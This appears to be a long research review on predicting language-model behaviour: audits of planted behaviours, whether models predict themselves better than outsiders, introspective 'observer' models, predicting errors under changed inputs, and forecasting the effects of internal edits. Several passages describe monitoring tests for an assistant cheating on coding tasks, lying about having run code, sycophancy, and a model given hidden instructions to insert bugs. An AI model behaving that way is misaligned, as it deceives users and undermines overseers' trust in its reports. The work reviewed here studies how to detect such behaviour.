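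Szablewski and colleagues found mixing in unrelated data a less dependable remedy. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless habits, such as steering conversations about food towards Italian dishes, and adjusted the methods to produce each habit about equally often. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, mixing in unrelated data made the habit harder to find in two, easier in two and about the same in four. Training a different model on the responses of a model that already had the habit had a much larger effect, reducing the oracles' success from an average of 41.1% to 16.3%. A tool's score in an audit therefore depends heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour.

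This objection seems to apply less to Pando's results. Wang and colleagues looked for such traces in its models without explanations, and on average under 3% of the words they decoded from the activation differences related to the training aim. Using gradients also doesn't require comparing the model with an earlier version. But the training damaged these models in other ways. Their chat quality fell to about 86% of the original's, and some that had learned to answer only yes or no produced nothing after "because". Such a model has lost the tendency to explain its answers, so it differs from a capable model that withholds its reasons.

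The damage may also have made some tools look worse than they are. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the models with a gentler method and the same rules. The logit lens tended to improve most in the models whose knowledge and chat quality recovered most, though this is only a correlation.

Karvonen and colleagues consider it unclear whether uplift on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones, and they did not try relevance patching on CHIVE's claims. The method would need some adaptation there. Pando's models give a single yes or no, so the scores for those two answers are the obvious pair to compare. For `randomNum`, a researcher would first have to choose a similar pair, such as the scores for "9" and "11" at the point where Gemma states the top of the range. The method could then rank the words already in the prompt, including `max` and `min`. It could not score a comment that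 someone proposed to add, because the model would not have processed it yet.

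## Does a model predict its own behaviour better than an outsider can?

A model sometimes predicts its own behaviour better than an outsider can, mostly on narrow tasks with short answers. On the varied prompt edits that CHIVE collected, training made models much better at predicting their own behaviour, but a different model trained on the same data predicted that behaviour just as well.

A model can predict its own behaviour correctly without having special knowledge of itself. For example, it may predict that a user's opinion would sway it because its training data describes language models as easily swayed, which an outsider could also know. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) uses "self-modelling" for the ability to describe one's own behaviour correctly, wherever the knowledge comes from. The stronger claim that a model has privileged access means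 that it can use information about itself that an outside predictor can't.

Without special training, even strong models make simple mistakes when predicting their own behaviour. Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 an arithmetic problem, which it answered correctly with 623. Adding a short misleading statement changed the answer to 622 in 9 of 10 trials, but GPT-5.5 predicted that the edit would make no difference. In another test, Claude Opus 4.7 predicted a 92% chance that its code for a small programming task would call a built-in function such as `max()`, but only one of its five programs did.

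### The standard test

To test for privileged access, researchers record how a model M behaves on many prompts and turn the records into questions with known answers. They fine-tune both M and a second model N on these questions, then ask both models new questions about M. If M does better than N, its own weights may have helped, because N could have learned the same general facts about M from the training data.

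M could also predict its own behaviour better than N does just because it learns faster. Researchers can check this by having both models predict N's behaviour instead. If N does better on that test, a difference in general ability can't explain both results.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, ran this test with GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. They asked about simple properties of a model's response to a hypothetical prompt. An invented example is "If someone asked you to continue the list Peru, Kenya, Nepal, what would be the second letter of your answer?" Each model predicted itself better than the other model could, by 48.5% to 31.8% for one model and 49.4% to 36.6% for the other. When further training changed a model's behaviour, its self-predictions shifted towards the new behaviour, which is hard to explain if it had only memorised facts about the old one.

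Binder and colleagues also asked models whether a hint in the prompt, such as the user's own opinion, had changed their answer. Models predicting themselves were right 74.5% of the time and outsiders 76.5%, so self-prediction had no advantage.

Two later papers give opposite but accurate summaries of this work because they refer to different experiments. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that models predict themselves better than an equally trained observer does. Karvonen and colleagues cite it as finding no privileged access when the question is about hints. In a forum discussion of the paper, *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, one of Binder's co-authors wrote that it is easy to run experiments in which models have no advantage in predicting themselves.

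In every version of the test, training M to predict itself also changes M, so the trained model is predicting an earlier version of itself.

### Why shared weights can help

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model M might predict its own behaviour by simulating itself. If M is asked for the second letter of the country it would add to a list, it could compute the country much as it would when continuing the list, then pick out the letter. An outside model can follow the same procedure, but its weights may produce a different country. It would have to learn M's tendencies from examples, while M only has to learn to use a computation it can already perform.

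A model can predict its own behaviour better than an outsider without anyone understanding its computation. Suppose a pocket calculator has an unknown fault that makes some of its answers wrong. Another calculator with the same fault would predict those errors perfectly, but an expert with a better calculator would not. A model that predicts its own behaviour therefore has a kind of access to its internals, but its success is not evidence that prediction requires a mechanistic explanation.

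Self-simulation should work best when the output being predicted is short. A model may be able to compute a single letter or word while answering a question about it, but it probably can't compute a 500-word reply, and how often such a reply would contain a certain mistake, before answering yes or no.

### Forecasting hints and activation patching

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested whether a model has privileged access to its internal workings as well as its outputs. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict the results of two kinds of intervention on itself, and trained Llama-3.1-8B to predict the same results for Qwen.

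One intervention was activation patching. The researchers gave the target the prompt "Paris is the capital of" but replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The predictor had to forecast whether the target's most likely next word would change and, if so, to what. The other intervention removed a hint such as "Hint: A" from the end of a multiple-choice question, and the predictor had to forecast the target's new answer. The table gives the percentage of forecasts that were exactly right.

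| Intervention on Qwen3-8B | Qwen, trained | Llama, trained | Qwen, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Removing a hint | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |

Qwen was better than Llama at predicting Qwen's behaviour in both cases, but only after training. In the patching task, each predictor also received the activation that the researchers inserted. This gave Qwen an advantage, because the activation was one of its own, while Llama had to learn to interpret it.

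Qwen's lead was larger on the hint task, even though that task supplied no activations. A likely reason is that Qwen could work out the answer it would give without the hint, whereas Llama would have had to learn which questions Qwen gets wrong and which wrong answers it tends to give.

A third task suggests that this advantage isn't limited to the model itself. Li and colleagues trained several models to describe what activates particular features in Llama-3.1-8B. A judge scored that model's descriptions of its own features at 76.2 out of 100, and its predecessor Llama-3-8B's descriptions of the same features at 77.0. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9, but this rose to 74.1 when the researchers first trained a layer to convert Llama-3.1-8B's activations into something close to the larger model's own. These results suggest that a predictor benefits from having activations similar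 to the target's, and that a closely related model may do as well as the target itself.

Self-explanation also needed less data. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% of its final score from the judge, while Qwen3-8B, trained on the same features, reached 35% of its own, lower final score.

### Better self-prediction without privileged access

Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE's experiments to train models on a much wider range of behaviours. After a model responds to a prompt, it is given a claim that a particular edit to the prompt would change some behaviour, and it answers yes or no. They trained Qwen3-8B on 36,824 such claims and the far larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on 40,368. Claude Opus had run the experiments on the smaller model, so training might have passed on some of Opus's knowledge. To avoid this, they had the larger model run the experiments on itself.

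Both models improved substantially on claims from new investigations. Some of these came from WildChat, like the training data, and others from transcripts produced by PETRI, an automated tool for provoking bad behaviour. On every set, the trained models came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts without special training.

The improvement also carried over to planted hints, which were not part of the training. In one test, a user gives an opinion on whether the writer of a Reddit post behaved badly, then asks for the model's verdict. Before training, Qwen3-8B always predicted that removing the opinion would change its verdict. Afterwards it recognised 82% of the cases in which the opinion had mattered and raised a false alarm in 9% of the others, compared with 67% and 12% for Opus. On exam questions with planted cues, however, its false-alarm rate was still 53%, against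 10% for Opus. The larger Qwen, by contrast, almost never predicted a change on the Reddit posts, and even after training it caught only 11% of the cases in which the opinion had mattered.

An 8-billion-parameter model can predict its own behaviour as well as Opus predicts it. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the smaller model does this by using knowledge that Opus lacks. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 23,944 claims about Qwen, then trained both on the same number of claims about Llama. The self-predictor did not beat the outsider in either case. The claims themselves seem to have taught both models how the target behaves.

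Zeng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using reinforcement learning. They trained models on questions about prompt edits, expected accuracy and other aspects of the models' own behaviour. Training improved self-modelling overall in three families of open models, and some of the improvement transferred to tasks left out of the training. However, comparisons between models did not consistently show privileged access.

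### An observer that shares the model's weights

The largest reported advantage for a model predicting its own behaviour comes from *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026). It adds an "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B, which uses the same weights as the assistant but answers questions about the assistant in the third person.

Half of the observer's training questions come before the assistant responds and ask what it will do. For the other half, the researchers instruct the assistant to adopt some trait, such as talking like a pirate, and the observer answers questions about the response without seeing that instruction. The researchers also trained two larger models, Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super, on the same data about Qwen.

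All three then took five tests that differed from the training:

- *Sycophancy* asks whether the assistant would have judged a moral dispute differently if the user had not given an opinion.
- *Harm pressure* asks whether the assistant changed its usual answer to a science question because the user mentioned building a weapon.
- *Reward hacking* asks whether the assistant is about to cheat on a coding task.
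- *WeirdChat* asks whether the assistant lied, for instance by pretending to be human or to have run some code.
- *Value leakage* asks whether something irrelevant would shift an estimate. In one case the assistant estimates the number of spots on all the world's giraffes, and a high estimate would send money to a bad cause.

The observer's mean AUROC was 0.907. The paper reports means of 0.684 for Inkling and 0.647 for Nemotron, although its detailed results for Inkling reach only 0.663. These are the AUROC scores for each test, using the best overall version of each outsider:

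| Test | Cases | Observer | Inkling | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1,500 | 0.863 | 0.615 | 0.607 |
| Harm pressure | 146 | 0.814 | 0.851 | 0.647 |
| Reward hacking | 40 | 0.985 | 0.550 | 0.775 |
| WeirdChat | 400 | 0.984 | 0.627 | 0.562 |
| Value leakage | 262 | 0.890 | 0.673 | 0.645 |

The observer had a large lead on four tests, but Inkling did slightly better on harm pressure.

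The outsiders' scores on WeirdChat are suspiciously low. GLM-5.3, a large model with no training on this data, scored 0.995 on that test from the transcripts alone. The transcripts therefore contained nearly everything a predictor needed, so lack of access to Qwen's weights can't explain why the trained outsiders did so badly. They may have learned poorly from the data or coped badly with the answer format. The paper doesn't train Qwen to predict Inkling or Nemotron, which might have helped identify the cause.

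GLM-5.3 is a better guide to what an outsider can do. It averaged 0.828 across the five tests, which reduced the observer's lead from more than 0.2 to about 0.08. When both reasoned in writing before answering, they scored almost the same, 0.823 for the observer and 0.822 for GLM-5.3. The observer still did clearly better on sycophancy, where the transcript often shows no sign that the user's opinion made a difference.

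Most of these tests concern something the assistant has already done. In a separate test, the predictors saw only a user's prompt and answered multiple-choice questions about the upcoming response, such as how it would begin. The observer was right 63% of the time, GLM-5.3 48% and an outsider trained on the same data 43%. An activation oracle did best, with 71%, so a tool that reads activations helped here, unlike in CHIVE's test. But the oracle's training had included predicting responses, and the test covered what Qwen would do with a given prompt, not how an edit would change its behaviour.

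### Why the results conflict

The choice of models can't easily explain the disagreement between Li and Karvonen, since both studies used Qwen3-8B and a version of Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks were very different, however. Li's hint task always involved the same kind of edit and a one-letter answer, while CHIVE's claims covered many kinds of edits and behaviours, often in long responses, which would be much harder for a model to simulate. Sycophancy and value leakage, where the observer in the November study did well, also involve short answers. But Binder and colleagues found no advantage on hints, so answer length is at most part of the explanation.

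Karvonen and colleagues offer two guesses. Privileged access may be fragile, appearing only with some models and tasks. Or varied tasks may need more training data, because a model must learn its general tendencies before it can benefit from privileged access. Li's results on feature descriptions are some evidence against the second guess, since the model's own advantage was greatest when data was scarce. But describing features is a different task, and nobody has repeated CHIVE's comparison with far more data.

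The observer's advantage also depends on how the researchers ask the question. Without written reasoning, the November study scored predictors by the probabilities they gave to each possible answer. With reasoning, it used a percentage that the predictor wrote down, which is a coarser measure. The paper suggests that this difference accounts for most of the observer's fall from 0.907 to 0.823. GLM-5.3 barely changed, from 0.828 to 0.822, perhaps because reasoning helped it enough to make up for the coarser measure.

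Sampling error may also have affected the mean, because a fifth of it comes from the reward-hacking test, which has only 20 examples of cheating and 20 of acceptable behaviour. This is less of a concern in CHIVE's comparison, which used 1,497 new claims about Qwen and 1,392 about Llama.

Together, the studies make it likely that models can have some privileged access on simple tasks, but they don't show that this access helps with prompt edits in general. The most useful missing experiment would train a strong reader such as GLM-5.3 on the observer's data. If the reader still did worse than the observer, lack of access would be a much better explanation than poor learning.

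### What the visible text already reveals

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) proposes a rule for when a model's report about itself counts as introspection. Suppose researchers alter a model's activations and its arithmetic becomes garbled. If the model then reports that something is wrong, it may only have read its own output, which an outsider could also do.

Ferrara therefore gives the visible text to an observer with unaltered activations and asks it the same questions. The observer's score is the text-only bound, and the model's reports count as introspection only if they score higher. For example, if a model detected changes to its activations with a hypothetical AUROC of 0.80 and the observer scored 0.78, almost all of the model's apparent self-knowledge would have been available in the text.

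The bound should come from the best available reader of the model's outputs. Ferrara defines it as the highest score among an unaltered copy of the model, a stronger model and a classifier trained on such outputs, but ran only the copy, which is the weakest of the three. Leaving out the other two didn't affect the conclusion, because the eight open models tested did no better than guessing at whether their activations had been altered (AUROC of about 0.5007), so there was no success for a better reader to account for.

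Probes on the activations of two of the models nonetheless detected the changes, with accuracies of 95.8% and 75.0%. A model that Ferrara fine-tuned for the task detected them almost perfectly. A model can therefore contain information about itself that it can't report, and training can sometimes teach it to report that information.

Zou and colleagues had more success with models that had not been trained for the task. They added a concept's direction to the activations at one of ten words and asked the model which word they had altered. The prompt stayed the same, so the text gave no clues. Three models averaged 44–66% correct, compared with 10% for guessing. However, the researchers had chosen the concepts, layer and strength that worked best in earlier trials. They also found small groups of attention heads, components that move information between words, that influenced whether the model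 reported a change and which word it named. This is good evidence that a model's reports can draw on its internal state, at least under favourable conditions.

In these experiments, models had to notice an edit rather than forecast its effect, but the same rule can apply to forecasts. In CHIVE's test, the trained Qwen models roughly matched Opus 4.8, a strong text-only reader, without clearly beating it. Their predictions were useful, but the models could have earned these scores without private knowledge.

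### Do a model's explanations help outsiders?

A model could also help an outsider predict its behaviour by explaining it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked other models to predict a model's answers with and without its explanations. The explanations raised accuracy for every model they tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Above a modest level of ability, larger models were not consistently better at explaining themselves.

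*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) doubts that such explanations come from introspection. A model can give different answers and explanations when given the same prompt twice, and its explanations may be coherent but misleading. These doubts are compatible with Mayne's results, because an explanation can improve predictions without describing the process that produced the answer, as Hong and Roth's experiment with Llama suggested.

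Researchers have tried to train models to explain themselves better, with uneven results. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method by Peter Hase and Christopher Potts (2026) that gained 35 percentage points when the prompt contained a planted hint, but only 2 points on more general benchmark questions.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained their two Qwen models on the written explanations from CHIVE's investigations. The larger model's score for recognising when a hint had determined its answer rose from 59% to 68%, while the smaller model didn't improve. On new investigations, the trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they made specific, confident and often wrong claims about the effects of edits. A strong predictor could already infer a lot from the transcript, so the explanations had less to add and were more likely to make its predictions worse.

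## Which predictions hold up when the inputs change in kind?

A model correctly picks option B on a multiple-choice algebra question about the degree of a field extension. When the options are labelled Alpha, Bravo, Charlie and Delta instead of A to D, it wrongly picks Delta. Huang, Tao and colleagues used this example on a poster for *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025). Relabelling the options is a single prompt edit, but people who deploy a model usually care about thousands of such edits at once. They have tested the model on one kind of input and want to know which of its answers to trust on another. A predictor fitted to the first kind may depend on a pattern that doesn't hold in the second, much as Lucas warned about formulas fitted to old policies.

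Two kinds of predictor have held up fairly well when the inputs change in kind. One uses activations known to help produce the answer, and the other uses the model's responses to a series of follow-up questions. Researchers tested them under different changes, so the results don't show which is better. Both use information collected after the model has processed the new input. CHIVE's predictors had a harder task because they had no information from a run on the edited prompt.

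### Checking whether the usual mechanism is working

Huang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct five tasks for which earlier research had described at least part of the mechanism. In one, the model reads "Ann and Ben were working at the school. Ben decided to give a ring to" and has to supply the name that occurs only once. According to the earlier research, models work out whether the answer is the first or the second name, then retrieve the name in that position. To find the activations that carry the position, Huang and colleagues searched for directions whose values they could swap between two sentences to change the answer as this account predicts.

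In a method called counterfactual simulation, researchers estimate how likely a model is to have answered a new input correctly. Suppose the input is a sentence with Chinese names, where the correct answer is the first name. The researchers copy the position activations from that sentence into a run on a familiar one, where the answer is the second name and the model normally gets it right. If the copied activations carry the value "first", the model should now give the first name in the familiar sentence. The researchers repeat this with many familiar sentences. The more reliably the model switches to the first name, the more likely they judge its original answer to be right.

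Their other method, value probing, only reads the activations. It trains a classifier on familiar sentences to distinguish "first" from "second". When the classifier gives neither value a high probability on a new sentence, the method predicts that the model's answer is wrong.

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two common alternatives. One is the model's confidence, measured by the probabilities it gave to the tokens it wrote. The other is a linear probe, trained on examples of right and wrong answers, that reads the activations at the last token of the prompt. The table gives AUROC scores on familiar inputs and then on changed ones, with one change per task.

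| Task | Change | Confidence | Probe on last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the name that occurs once | Chinese names | 0.935 → 0.767 | 0.822 → 0.607 | 0.999 → 0.997 |
| Say whether a price is within a range | New currency symbol | 0.793 → 0.631 | 0.955 → 0.627 | 0.907 → 0.856 |
| Name a city's country | Worked examples all from Suriname | 0.796 → 0.693 | 0.895 → 0.858 | 0.908 → 0.931 |
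| Answer exam questions | Extra option: "The correct answer is A" | 0.810 → 0.770 | 0.804 → 0.694 | 0.785 → 0.810 |
| Avoid answering about Harry Potter | Reworded request | 0.682 → 0.739 | 0.940 → 0.648 | 0.919 → 0.772 |

On familiar inputs, the probe was about as good as counterfactual simulation on most tasks. After the inputs changed, counterfactual simulation did best in 8 of 10 cases. But when the Harry Potter passages were longer, the model's confidence in the answer scored higher than counterfactual simulation (0.931 versus 0.860).

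In the city task, the model's confidence predicted its errors less well as the inputs became more unusual. With two worked examples from Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and its confidence predicted its errors with an AUROC of 0.903. With two examples from Suriname, it was right 72% of the time, and the AUROC fell to 0.693. Counterfactual simulation scored 0.93 in both cases.

Knowing the location of the causal variable explains only part of this advantage. Huang and colleagues also trained a probe on right and wrong answers at that location. It scored 0.806 with Chinese names, 0.693 with the new currency symbol and 0.694 with the extra exam option, well below counterfactual simulation each time. Value probing was also uneven, scoring 0.611 on Chinese names. Much of the gain therefore came from editing activations and observing the result. Karvonen and colleagues did not allow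 this in CHIVE's test, so the two findings are compatible.

Counterfactual simulation also requires a description of how the model does the task. For exam questions, which range from abstract algebra to international law, the researchers could use only the mechanism for choosing among labelled options, and the method did only slightly better than confidence. They understood the name and price tasks much better, but a short program could compute the right answers to those and check the model directly. Success on the city task is more useful because the method requires only the model's own answer, not the right country. It also needs no examples of wrong answers, which helps when errors are rare.

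### Asking the model follow-up questions

Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, predict whether a model's answer is right without using its internals. After the model answers, they ask it roughly 50 yes-or-no questions, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" and "Are you able to explain your answer?", and record the probability of "yes" for each. They combine these probabilities into a prediction using a linear formula fitted to answers already marked right or wrong. If a company doesn't reveal the probabilities, repeated sampling can estimate them with little loss of accuracy.

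The formula doesn't depend on the model's honesty or self-knowledge. If a model outputs "yes" to a question more often after its wrong answers, the formula can give that question a negative weight. When Sam and colleagues replaced the questions with unrelated text, the responses still carried useful information, although generally less.

For Llama 3 70B, the follow-up questions predicted correct answers on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, with an AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.712 for a linear probe on the last token's activations. On SQuAD, another question set, the scores were 0.894 and 0.707. The probe was better on some tasks with a fixed set of answers, such as recognising hateful posts, where it scored 1.000 and the follow-up questions scored 0.790.

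The method worked less well on OpenAI's models, the kind it was meant for. On Natural Questions it scored 0.678 for GPT-4o-mini, slightly below the 0.696 from sampling ten answers and checking how well they agreed. It was much better at detecting interference. On programming problems, it distinguished with 100% accuracy between an ordinary GPT-4o-mini and one with hidden instructions to put bugs in its code.

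Sam and colleagues then fitted predictors on one dataset or model and tested them on another. For a much simpler predictor, also in the table, they asked the model a single question about its confidence after it had answered.

| Fitted on → tested on | About 50 questions | One confidence question | Probe on last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD → Natural Questions | 0.896 | 0.798 | 0.490 |
| Natural Questions → SQuAD | 0.793 | 0.782 | 0.497 |
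| Llama 3B → 8B | 0.841 | 0.793 | not possible |
| Llama 8B → 70B | 0.830 | 0.782 | not possible |

The probe did no better than guessing on a new dataset, and it couldn't be used on another model because the models' activations differ in size. Predictions from the follow-up questions held up much better. But in the second row, 50 questions predicted barely better than one, so most of the remaining predictive power came from the model's own estimate of its confidence.

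### Why the two results can't be ranked

Huang kept the task the same and changed its wording, language or format, while Sam changed the whole dataset or the model being predicted. A method that works on Chinese names might fail on a new set of questions, and the reverse is just as possible.

The two studies also compared their best methods with different weak alternatives. The only output-based method in Huang's comparison was the model's confidence in its tokens. The internal methods in Sam's comparison were a probe on the last token and another on the scores for the whole vocabulary, and neither requires knowing how the model does the task. Each study therefore left out the kind of method that did best in the other. Both studies show that a probe on the last token can do very well on familiar data but fail badly when the inputs change. It is therefore too simple to say that either internal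 or output-based methods are better in general.

Both studies used a version of Llama 3 8B, so it should be feasible to compare their methods directly. Researchers could ask the follow-up questions after Llama answers Huang's reworded prompts. Testing counterfactual simulation on the other study's questions would be harder, because it needs a known mechanism for those questions.

### Errors that confidence misses

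A tool that reads activations is most valuable when a model is wrong but its output looks confident. In *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) measured how much probes add to what confidence already predicts about a model's errors. He trained linear probes to predict how badly a model would do on each next token of Wikipedia text. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the probe's scores had a rank correlation of 0.549 with the model's actual loss. After he controlled for confidence and the overall size of the activations, the correlation fell to 0.282. Across 13 models, these controls removed an average of 57.7% of the correlation.

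The part that remains varies a lot between models. It was 0.313 in Mistral 7B and 0.093 in Llama 3.1 8B, although the two have the same number of layers and attention heads. A monitor that works on one model may therefore detect almost nothing in another.

Carmichael next applied the probes, without retraining, to three chat models answering reading-comprehension, medical and general-knowledge questions. He flagged the 20% of questions with the worst probe scores and, separately, the 20% with the lowest confidence. In seven of the nine combinations of model and test, the probe alone caught between 10.9% and 13.4% of the errors.

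The probe may add little, because flagging questions at random would also catch some errors that confidence misses. Qwen 2.5 7B got 40% of the medical questions wrong, and the probe alone caught 13.4% of those errors. If confidence had caught a third of them, random flagging would have caught a fifth of the other two-thirds, or 13.3% of the total. When GPT-2 predicted text, the probe alone caught 14.4% of the errors. By Carmichael's own baseline, random flagging would have caught 13.0% that confidence missed.

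The probes also failed on confident errors, which matter most here. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, their AUROC for separating confident false answers from confident true ones was 0.499 to 0.568, where 0.5 is chance. There is good evidence that activations contain some information about errors beyond confidence, but little evidence that these probes are a better way to detect errors on unfamiliar questions.

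### Forecasting before the model sees the input

All of these methods need the model to process the new input first. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, instead predict success from a description of the question and the model's past results. They wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, including logical reasoning, knowledge of particular fields and how unusual the question is. A language model uses the rubrics to rate each question on each demand, from 0 (none) to 5 or more. A further rating covers how hard the answer is to guess.

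In their simplest illustration, a model has ability levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2. For actual forecasts, they train a predictor on the ratings of questions the model has already attempted, which they did for 15 models using 16,108 questions from 63 tasks.

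This predictor did better than two black-box alternatives, one using numerical representations of the question's text and the other a fine-tuned language model. Its lead was greatest on new tasks and benchmarks, a larger change than rewording a prompt, probably because questions with very different wording can still make similar demands. But the ratings may miss the kind of failure that Huang and colleagues studied. Renaming the options Alpha to Delta leaves the algebra as hard as before, so a difficulty rating does little to predict that the model will now get it wrong.

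### Guessing a model's rule from its attention

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tried to use internals to make the same sort of forecast. Like Pando's models, theirs followed rules that the researchers could check. They trained 270 small networks to classify strings of brackets as valid, such as `(())`, or invalid, such as `(((`. A network could classify every training string correctly by checking either that the numbers of opening and closing brackets were equal or that the brackets were properly nested.

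The string `())(` separates the two rules because it has two brackets of each kind but closes one before opening it. All the networks were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, but some accepted nearly all strings like this one and others rejected most of them. Eighteen networks with a single layer judged these strings by the first bracket alone, which they did not do on familiar strings.

A transcript of familiar cases says almost nothing about which rule a network will apply, since the networks gave nearly identical answers. Their attention heads were more informative. In some networks, a head at the end of the string singled out the positions where more brackets had closed than opened, or singled out all the others. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues expected networks with such a head to follow the nesting rule. They tested this, a broader set of attention statistics and a predictor that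 knew only the training settings, such as the number of layers. These are the AUROC scores on networks left out of the fitting:

| Information used | Settings seen before | New settings |
|---|---|---|
| A head that tracks nesting | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the predictor's data included other networks trained with the same settings, knowing how a network was trained improved predictions more than examining its internals. With unfamiliar settings, knowing how it was trained barely helped, but the internals were still useful. A similar approach worked on 79 small language models that turned statements into questions, where one type of attention head predicted the grammatical rule with an AUROC of 0.76.

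Anyone able to query a network could more easily find out which rule it follows by typing `())(`. Examining the internals helps when nobody has thought of an input that would reveal the rule, but the researchers had to know the two possible rules to recognise the relevant heads. They also needed many comparable networks to establish that the heads were a reliable sign of the rule, and developers of a frontier model have only a few.

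The heads that predicted the nesting rule did not always help carry it out. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues ablated the attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions. On unfamiliar strings, this weakened the nesting rule in networks with one type of nesting head, as expected, but strengthened it in networks with another type, where the heads seemed to be interfering with it. They conclude that an internal pattern can predict behaviour without causing it.

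This conflicts less with Huang's results than it appears to, because Huang and colleagues predicted one model's individual answers, while Li, Kaufmann and colleagues predicted which of many networks had learned a rule. A side effect of learning the rule can be enough to predict that. The reversal appears when the heads are sorted by what they do on unfamiliar strings. But the forecast uses only what they do on familiar strings, and when the heads are sorted that way, ablation tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types.

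The ablations lowered accuracy on familiar strings by just 0.6% on average, but often had large effects on unfamiliar ones. The correlation between the two effects was only 0.24, so measuring an ablation on familiar strings would have been a poor way to predict its effect on unfamiliar ones.

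## Can the effect of an internal edit be forecast without understanding the mechanism?

Often it can. Simple formulas fitted to the results of earlier edits have predicted the effects of new ablations and steering edits fairly well, without explaining how the model works. They do worst when the effect of ablating one component depends on which others are already missing. Choosing which components or directions to edit is also necessary, and can draw on a lot of earlier research.

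Making an internal edit requires access to the model's internals, but forecasting its effect might not. For instance, a predictor given only transcripts could guess that steering a model towards concise answers will make it give fewer examples. Researchers have hardly tested such predictors on internal edits, so most of the evidence compares different ways of using internal access.

### Solving for the effect of each component

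In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli treats every edit as an equation. Researchers choose a list of components and an output to measure, such as the score for one word minus the score for another. They edit several components at once, run the model on many prompts and record the average change in the output. They repeat this with other combinations, then solve the equations for the effect of each component.

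Suppose, with invented numbers, that pushing two attention heads up by one unit each raises the output by 5, and that pushing head 1 up and head 2 down by one unit each raises it by 1. If the effects add, head 1 contributes 3 per unit and head 2 contributes 2, because 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 − 2 = 1. An engineer can then forecast the effect of an untried edit. Pushing head 1 up by half a unit and head 2 up by one unit should raise the output by 3.5.

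The general equation is y = Ax + w. In the example, y is the list of measured changes (5 and 1), the rows of A describe the two edits (1, 1 and 1, −1), and x holds the effects to be found (3 and 2). The last term, w, is the part of each change that adding up the effects does not predict. If the new edit raises the output by 3.3 instead of the predicted 3.5, its w is −0.2.

The combinations have to differ. If every edit pushed both heads up together, the engineer would learn that their effects total 5, but not whether they are 3 and 2 or 5 and 0. Repeating the same combination would make the estimate of the total more precise without separating the two effects.

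If only a few components matter, mapping their effects can take fewer edits than there are components. Erramilli tested this on a small transformer trained on sequences from two hidden Markov models, which are random processes whose state can't be observed directly. Four of the 32 places mapped in the network accounted for 98.4% of the total squared effect. A method that looks for a few large effects reached a held-out R-squared of 0.935 after 12 combined edits. A method that didn't assume the large effects were few needed 32 edits to do as well.

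### Why very large and very small edits mislead

Language models aren't linear, so the size of an edit matters. Suppose that pushing a head by an amount s changes the output by 3s − 0.5s². For small pushes, the output changes by about 3 per unit. A push of 2 changes it by 4, which gives an estimated rate of 2 per unit. Very small pushes avoid this problem but magnify measurement error. If the recorded change is off by 0.01, a push of 0.001 gives a rate that is off by 10. The two errors have the smallest total, about 0.14, when the push is also about 0.14.

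Gradients directly give the rate at which the response changes for very small edits, but they don't show how the response levels off as edits grow. In the small transformer, they overestimated the effects of the larger edits, and the held-out R-squared was 0.818. Erramilli then fitted a single scaling factor to some real edits and multiplied every predicted effect by it. This raised R-squared to 0.960, close to the 0.969 of a map fitted entirely to real edits. Calibrating with just eight edits gave 0.948.

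A single number can make this correction only if the responses of different components level off in similar proportions. It also can't account for an effect that appears only when two components change together. These figures come from one small network, so they don't show how often such a correction would work in a language model.

### Backup heads and self-repair

A well-known example of components that depend on one another comes from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. In the task with Ann and Ben, the model has to supply the name that occurs only once. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced this ability to a circuit, a set of components that together produce a behaviour. Three attention heads called name movers raise the score of the correct name. When the researchers removed all three, the correct name's lead over the other name fell by only 5%, because other heads made up for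 the loss, an effect called self-repair.

Eight of the heads that compensate are known as backup name movers. Two others, the negative name movers, normally lower the score of a name that earlier heads are copying. When the name movers are removed, the negative heads have less to suppress, so they lower the name's score less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found that these two heads account for 39% of the self-repair, and that they work differently from the backups.

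Erramilli removed whole groups of these heads and measured the change in the correct name's lead. Removing the name movers alone lowered the lead by 0.46, and removing the backups alone lowered it by 0.35. Removing both lowered it by far more than the sum of the two effects. In the comparison with the negative heads, removing the name movers alone lowered the lead by 0.30, and removing the negative heads alone raised it by 2.27.

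| Heads removed | Change if the effects simply added | Measured change |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers and backups | −0.81 | −1.87 |
| Name movers and negative heads | +1.97 | +0.14 |

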